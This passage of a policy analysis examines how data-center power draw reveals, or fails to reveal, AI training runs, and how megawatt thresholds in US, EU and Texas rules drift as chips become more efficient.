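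Distance makes this harder, since chips in pretraining have to exchange results constantly. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI worked through an example of a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. RL may be easier to divide. The chips that generate the answers need regular copies of the model's latest weights, but they don't have to exchange results with the rest at every step, so they could probably be in another building or state.

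The largest training runs may soon need more than one site. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run in two years' time could use about 2.5 million H100e if past trends continued. The largest site it knows of today, Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million. To set an upper limit on the size of a developer's training run, an observer would have to add up all the sites the developer could use, including any that aren't in the public databases.

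### What the pattern of power draw adds

So far the observer has known only how much power a site can draw. A meter reading would show how much it does draw, but even then the observer could tell little about the type of work.

Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours and 1,423 MWh, including the energy used by everything else in the data center. Removing the overhead that Morrison and colleagues assume leaves about 650 watts per GPU. GPUs generating text, which is essentially the same work as serving users, drew about 600 watts. Moving thousands of chips from serving to pretraining would therefore raise their power use by only about 8%. Newkirk and colleagues put the average power draw of whole servers during training at 70% to 80% of the rated maximum, close to the average for AI sites in general.

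Training is easier to recognize by its rapid power swings, which don't show up in hourly averages. In pretraining, thousands of chips repeatedly compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. According to *EasyRider*, an H100's power drops by 80% within milliseconds when the exchange begins. For 50,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that is a swing of 28 MW from the chips alone. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that, without smoothing, the swing passes through the distribution equipment and the substation to the grid connection, because the chips change power in sync. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) mentions swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

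Power use also has slower patterns. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a set of measured power traces, covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Each time the run saved its progress, computation largely stopped and power fell almost to the level of an idle GPU. During serving, power swung repeatedly as the model switched between reading a prompt and writing the reply, but it showed no such deep, regular drops.

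In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether training can be detected by its rhythm in power readings taken at the facility's input. In their model, a training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and the pace drifts as chips warm up or slow down. Serving has no fixed pace because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. When nobody tried to disguise the run, their method recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needs at least two power readings a second.

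Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power traces, and their result depends on serving being irregular. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, serving had a rhythm because the test replaced each finished request with a new one, so whole groups of requests started and ended together. A public service, where users arrive at random times, is probably closer to the simulation. A company that generates text in bulk, for example as training data, might look more like the test. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method detects any load with a similar cycle, whether or not it is training.

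A good power trace could narrow two of the unknowns in the formula. The number of days the rhythm lasts would give the run's duration, and the size of the swings relative to the site's total power would roughly indicate the run's share of that power. Utilization and chip type would still have to come from other sources. The observer would need a fast meter on the site to get such a trace.

### Reinforcement learning and smoothing equipment

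Part of an RL run looks like serving because it is largely the same work, with a program in place of the user. The size of that part depends on how the developer organizes the run.

In synchronous RL, the model writes a full batch of answers before any training takes place. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of such a run on a model with 32 billion weights. Writing took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were longer. Because the load alternates between writing and training, a fast meter might detect a slow cycle that repeats once per step. However, *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) measured the power of 32 H100s in the different phases and found that, by default, the GPUs ran close to top clock speed even while they waited for data, which uses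 power without producing more results. Lower clock speeds reduced power in every phase, and the phases took about as long as before, so an owner can noticeably change a site's power draw while hardly changing the work it does.

In asynchronous RL, some chips generate answers continuously while others train the model on them. Olmo 3 used this method, and generating answers was so much slower than training that the training chips sat idle about 75% of the time and drew only 130 to 220 watts. In the final stages of training the larger reasoning model, the chips generating answers used 87% of the energy. Most of the power use measured at the site's meter would look like that of a chatbot serving many users.

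*Singularity-Bench*, a 2026 test in which an AI agent carried out several machine learning tasks on its own, allows a small-scale comparison of the training stages. Pretraining kept all four of the agent's GPUs busy most consistently, while RL used them in short bursts with pauses in between. The test recorded GPU activity rather than power, and a large cluster has far more than four GPUs.

So an observer can still tell pretraining from serving, but can't reliably tell RL from serving. This matters more when RL is a larger part of the run. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, the final stages took about 97,000 GPU-hours and the base model took 1.12 million, so an observer who recognized only pretraining would have missed little. Developers of the leading models may well use a larger share of their computation for RL, in which case the observer would underestimate the length of their runs.

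Smoothing equipment is a bigger problem because it can hide pretraining as well. Owners have good reasons to install it, since large swings can damage generators and destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centers have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause. The design it describes stores energy in the rack, so when rack power suddenly falls by 80%, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. If such equipment works roughly like a 30-second average, it reduces a swing that repeats every second to about 1% of its original size or less.

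Grid rules may also hide the rhythm of training. Song and colleagues report that the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, limits changes in a data center's load to 10 MW per minute, and the Danish operator to 60 MW per minute. If the Alberta limit applies from one second to the next, the power a site draws from the grid can change by less than 0.1 MW in the half second between two phases of training, however large the site is. The rhythm would still exist inside the building, between the racks and the batteries, but a meter at the grid connection would not detect it.

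### Steady power and growing runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer runs and better chips. Longer runs and better chips don't require a site to have more power, and neither does using more chips for one run if the developer takes them from other work at the same site.

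Suppose a site stays full at the same power for three years, and its owner replaces the chips as they improve. At 40% a year, its capacity grows 2.7-fold. If the developer also gives its largest run twice the share of the site and extends it from 60 to 90 days, that run becomes eight times as large. In the extreme case, the developer starts with a tenth of the site for 60 days and ends with the whole site for 180. Together with better chips, this would be enough to keep up with fivefold yearly growth for about two years and eight months:

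30 × 1.4^*t* = 5^*t*, so *t* ≈ 2.7 years

After that, the developer would need more power or more sites. Few owners seem to refit their halls often enough to get the full gain from better chips, so eightfold is optimistic for many sites. Even without a refit, the larger share and the longer run would triple the training compute. Training runs can therefore grow several-fold over several years while a full site's power stays steady. Training methods also improve, which changes the capability a developer gets from each FLOP.

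## Power and size as triggers in AI rules

A training run can grow several-fold while the site's power stays the same, so a rule that applies only above a certain number of megawatts can miss that growth. Suppose a government requires every AI data center above 100 MW to report what it trains. A developer with a 95 MW site would be exempt. Two chip upgrades might quadruple the site's computation, but the developer would still be exempt.

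### Why regulators look at power

Large sites are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment and permits. Building one takes thousands of workers from several organizations, and Epoch AI argues that an AI project of this size would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. An inspector can measure a site's power from the edge of the property, without access to the owner's code, models or customer data. That makes a power limit easier for rival companies or countries to accept than a limit that requires giving inspectors access to the computers.

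Outsiders have already enforced a power-related rule this way. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Memphis site, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in April 2025. Residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Photographs were enough to settle this dispute because turbines can be counted from the air, but they could not have settled a dispute about training.

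A regulator could use a power figure to find sites, to decide which of them must report, or to judge how much training took place. Power is most useful for finding sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, puts the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e. Power is a poor guide to how much training took place, because even when the chips are known, the plausible size of one run at Stargate Abilene varies thirtyfold. Its usefulness for deciding which sites must report depends mostly on how fast computation per megawatt changes.

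### How a megawatt threshold drifts

The capacity identity implies that the most computation a site can do below a given power threshold rises in proportion to compute per watt. If compute per watt grows by 40% a year and nothing else changes, the permitted computation doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 2.1 years and reaches 5.4 times its original level after five years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a faster rate of improvement, a factor of 1.6 a year, which would double the permitted computation in under 18 months.

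The same drift is visible from the other side, by fixing the computation and asking how much power it needs. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about any large computing cluster they had or were acquiring, including its location and total computing power. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster counted if it could theoretically do 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, stood in a single data center and had network links of over 100 gigabits per second. In H100-equivalents, the threshold is:

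10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100e

The table shows how much IT power this takes and what it costs. The power figures use Epoch AI's estimate of computation per megawatt for three of Google's buildings in Omaha, and the costs assume $3.0 billion per building.

| Building and opening date | H100e per MW of IT power | IT power for 10²⁰ operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (April 2024) | 506 | 100 MW | $3.8 billion |
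| 3 (June 2026, estimate) | 1,405 | 36 MW | $1.4 billion |
| 5 (July 2028, projection) | 5,076 | 10 MW | $0.4 billion |

If a regulator had converted the threshold into 100 MW of IT power in April 2024 and never updated it, the rule would exempt sites with up to 140,000 H100e by June 2026. By mid-2028, it would exempt sites with up to half a million, ten times the intended limit. The 2028 figure is speculative, but a site using Nvidia's Rubin, which is already on sale, needs only about 21 MW to reach the original threshold.

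If the projection for 2028 is roughly right, drift would also make sites harder to find. A cluster large enough to fall under the former US reporting rule would then need only 10 MW, about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

### Which operations count

The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations" but did not specify how many bits each number should have. For new chips, this omission matters about as much as several years of drift. A cluster of Rubin chips that reaches 10²⁰ operations per second needs about 90 MW of IT power if the regulator counts 16-bit operations, 21 MW at 8 bits and 10 MW at 4 bits. A company could argue that only the format it trains in should count, because the order covered capacity "for training AI".

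In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the rule that settled some of these details (Federal Register, 2024). It excluded the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it still didn't name a number format. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so two neighboring sites with fast enough links might have counted as one cluster.

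Companies would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for clusters or models, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is trivial for a firm that can afford such a cluster.

The proposal was not yet final in November 2024, according to the policy tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind it on January 20, 2025, as the White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The 10²⁰ threshold is still a useful example, but it no longer imposes a duty under that order.

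### Thresholds for models

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Other AI laws also base thresholds on training operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 of 2025 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶.

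A training run can reach the order's compute threshold on a cluster well below its cluster threshold. A cluster that just reaches 10²⁰ operations per second would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilization. A developer that took 180 days could do the same run with about 8,100 H100e, a sixth of the cluster threshold. At the computation per megawatt of Google's third Omaha building, that would take under 6 MW. A rule based on site size would therefore miss some runs that a rule based on training compute covers, even before any drift.

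A threshold based on training compute covers the same amount of computation even as chips improve, because an operation counts the same on any chip. It is also closer to what lawmakers care about. But training compute can't be measured with a power meter or seen in a photograph, so the regulator depends largely on the developer's own count.

### Megawatts in energy law

Most megawatt thresholds now in force have nothing to do with overseeing AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law on large users of electricity, applies to anyone who requests a new or larger grid connection that would bring a site's total load above 75 MW, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the land, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to change or withdraw this one. They must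 also describe their backup generators, which the grid operator can order them to use in an emergency. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* describes the law's aims as making large customers pay a fair share of system costs and keeping their load manageable when the grid is under stress.

For that purpose, megawatts are a sensible unit, and drift isn't a problem because a 75 MW site puts about the same load on a power line whether its chips are from 2022 or 2026. A refit that doubles the site's computation within its existing connection doesn't trigger the law, and there is no reason it should.

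The European Union uses a much lower threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on every data center whose installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. The purpose is to rate data centers for sustainability, so most of the data concern energy, water, waste heat and renewable power. The Commission published a first draft of the rating scheme in March 2026, according to its *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026), and a revised draft with a mandatory label in July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*.

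The EU reports include information that an AI regulator would want, such as each site's location, floor area, installed IT power and total server capacity. When operators upgrade a server, they must recalculate its capacity if a recognized method exists, so European authorities could in principle see a refit that leaves power unchanged. In practice, the capacity figure may reveal little about AI, because it comes from a general server benchmark and one permitted way to estimate it uses a table of ordinary processors. The Commission and national governments must also keep data on individual sites confidential and publish only totals and averages.

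In the United States, a July 2025 executive order on building data centers faster defines a qualifying project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work such as training or inference. Because the order offers help, including the use of federal land, developers have a reason to exceed the threshold, whereas a rule that imposes duties gives them a reason to stay just below it.

### A moratorium that starts at 20 MW

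One American bill uses megawatts to restrain AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, and Sanders' office called it a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

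The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors. A site counts as an AI data center if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it either can deliver 20 kW or more to a single rack or cools its hardware directly with liquid. A site of any power also counts if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

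The bill gives no reason for choosing 20 MW, but its rack and cooling conditions make the definition narrower than a power threshold alone would, since an ordinary rack typically draws less than 20 kW. The bill also counts adjoining or connected sites under common control as one, so a company couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into 19 MW buildings. It could still do so by putting 19 MW sites in different towns, unless a court decided that a fiber-optic cable makes them "connected".

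The ban on upgrading matters most at a site whose power is already at its limit. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either, but if it includes putting new chips in an existing hall, the ban would stop growth in computation that a ban on new buildings alone would allow. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and more, but not its chips or computing capacity. The secretary could inspect sites, but the reports alone wouldn't show a refit unless it changed one of the quantities they cover.

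The next table converts the megawatt thresholds into computation, again using the Omaha estimates. The conversion also uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for thresholds that refer to the whole facility.

| Rule | Threshold | April 2024 | June 2026 | Mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, reporting rule | 500 kW of IT power | 250 | 700 | 2,500 |
| U.S. Senate, moratorium bill | 20 MW | 8,400 | 23,000 | 85,000 |
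| Texas Legislature, S.B. 6 | 75 MW | 32,000 | 88,000 | 317,000 |
| White House, building order | 100 MW of new load | 42,000 | 117,000 | 423,000 |

(H100e at a site exactly at the threshold.)

Of the four, only the moratorium bill is meant to limit AI, so the drift undermines only that bill's purpose. By mid-2028, a site just under 20 MW could exceed the old federal reporting threshold of 50,500 H100e, and the bill could then cover it only under its vaguer "at scale" clause.

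### Power in proposals for international agreements

Proposals for international agreements on AI usually set their limits in computation rather than megawatts, and use data on power use to look for undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement to stop work towards AI that greatly outperforms people at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban any group of chips larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities.

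Training times explain why the number is so small. At 40% utilization, 16 H100e take nine days to do 10²² operations but two and a half years to do 10²⁴. An unmonitored group of that size could break the approval rule, but it would be too slow for the training that the agreement bans outright.

Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kW with their servers and cooling, and two Rubin chips exceed the limit. No satellite or grid operator could pick out such a load among ordinary buildings. So Scher and colleagues combine power monitoring with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds information from data center equipment suppliers and checks of a building's design during construction, so that inspectors can rule out hidden rooms.

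Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and asked how small a facility can get before each measure stops working. They divided enforcement into monitoring the chips governments know about, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips that owners have hidden. The first two remain feasible at small sizes because inspectors can track individual chips. There are also few factories to watch, since TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Finding hidden chips is the first to fail as facilities shrink, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, has many more buildings to hide among, and employs fewer people who might talk.

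They illustrate the gap with older data from Epoch AI, which had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips at known facilities and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, of the remaining chips had no known owner.

A determined government could also hide the power supply. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough to run more than 100,000 H100s. A secret site with its own reactor would not appear in grid records, though it would still have to release its heat. Such a reactor also becomes less necessary as chips improve.

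### Ways to correct for drift

**Thresholds in operations per second** don't drift as chips improve. The regulator has to name a number format and define which machines form one cluster. It also needs the owner's chip records, because an outside estimate can easily be off by a factor of two. To avoid the rule, owners might split a cluster into two smaller ones or slow its links to just under the limit.

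Such a threshold also covers more companies over time, because the cost of reaching it falls. The Omaha estimates show a drop of almost tenfold between 2024 and 2028. All six sites in the earlier comparison, including Huawei's at Wuhu, are already above 10²⁰ operations per second.

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly, and the department expected the updates to limit the number of additional companies, which would mean raising the threshold. But Koopmanschap and Barten, like Scher and colleagues, expect a given capability to need less computation as training methods improve, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. The choice between raising and lowering it therefore depends on whether a regulator wants to watch the leading companies or is worried about a specific capability.

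A regulator could instead keep the megawatt threshold and **lower it on a schedule**:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold ÷ 1.4^*t*

On a fixed schedule, a 100 MW threshold falls to 71 MW after one year, 51 MW after two and 26 MW after four. The schedule requires no chip records, and companies know the thresholds in advance. However, efficiency may improve faster than the assumed rate. If the threshold had started at 100 MW of IT power in April 2024, it would reach 24 MW in July 2028, but Google's projected building would need only 10 MW for the same computation. A 24 MW site with that building's chips could hold 120,000 H100e, more than twice the intended limit.

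A single schedule also can't suit every company. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 188 MW at Wuhu's computation per megawatt but 36 MW at Lake Mariner's. The regulator could instead set the threshold each year from the best chips on sale, which would follow progress more closely but give developers less notice. A data center takes one to three years to build, so a 60 MW site planned while the threshold is 100 MW might be above the threshold when it opens.

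Under rules that require **chip declarations**, owners report which chips they have, and inspectors can check the report against the site's power. Suppose a site with 100 MW of IT power declares 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each uses about 2.1 kW, including servers and networks, so together they account for 42 MW. The other 58 MW could be unused, or it could supply ordinary servers or nearly 28,000 undeclared B200s, so an inspector would have good reason to visit.

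The check is less good at catching owners who misstate the type of chip. An owner who declares 72,000 H100s at a 100 MW site, but has Rubin chips with the capacity of 245,000 H100s, would pass because both use all the power. Catching this takes serial numbers, sales records or an inspection. Still, it is hard to invent a list of chips that matches both the meter readings and the manufacturer's sales. The main drawback is that owners have to give the government commercially sensitive information, which is why both the EU regulation and the Commerce Department's proposal promise confidentiality.

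A declaration goes out of date when the chips change, so it needs to be accompanied by reports on refits. A site with 30 MW of IT power and the chips of Google's first Omaha building has about 15,000 H100e. With Rubin chips it would have about 74,000, which would put it above 10²⁰ operations per second without a new grid connection, and possibly without a new permit. A rule could require a report whenever a site's computing capacity rises by, say, 25%, so that operators don't have to report every server replacement. Quarterly reports like those in the Commerce Department's proposal would serve much the same purpose, but both approaches depend on owners reporting honestly.

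### Power as a first filter

Megawatts seem most defensible as a first filter, which picks out the sites that have to answer further questions. A filter should miss as few large clusters as possible, even if it includes many sites that turn out not to matter. That means setting it by the best chips anyone could have:

filter in MW of IT power = computation of concern ÷ compute per watt of the best available chips

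Rubin chips totaling 50,500 H100e need about 21 MW, which happens to be close to the moratorium bill's 20 MW threshold. Today a site below 20 MW couldn't run enough Rubin chips at full power to reach 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, even with perfect cooling. However, an owner who caps the power of each chip could install enough of them for their combined rated performance to exceed that level.

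The number of sites above such a filter is still manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW. There are surely more now, but an international body could write to all of their owners and visit the sites whose answers don't fit the evidence. A power filter also doesn't rely on owners' honesty to identify sites, whereas any threshold measured in operations probably does.

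The objection to a lower power threshold is that it catches more ordinary data centers. A large share of new sites at 100 MW are probably for AI, but a 10 MW threshold also catches many cloud, bank and telecom data centers, as well as Bitcoin mines. Below 10 MW, satellites become unreliable, so the regulator loses the independent check that made power an attractive trigger. Extra conditions like those in the moratorium bill help for now, but they will exclude fewer ordinary data centers as servers become denser. Under the bill, a cloud data center above 20 MW might already count as an AI data center if it has a single 20 kW rack.

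How much this matters depends on what happens to a site above the threshold. The EU already collects yearly forms from data centers as small as 500 kW, and a bank that has to state once a year that it owns no AI chips loses very little. A construction ban would stop work on every ordinary site it caught by mistake. A low megawatt threshold is therefore much easier to justify for a short declaration than for a ban. Even then, the regulator would have to lower the threshold again within a year or two, because newer chips would let smaller sites do the same work.
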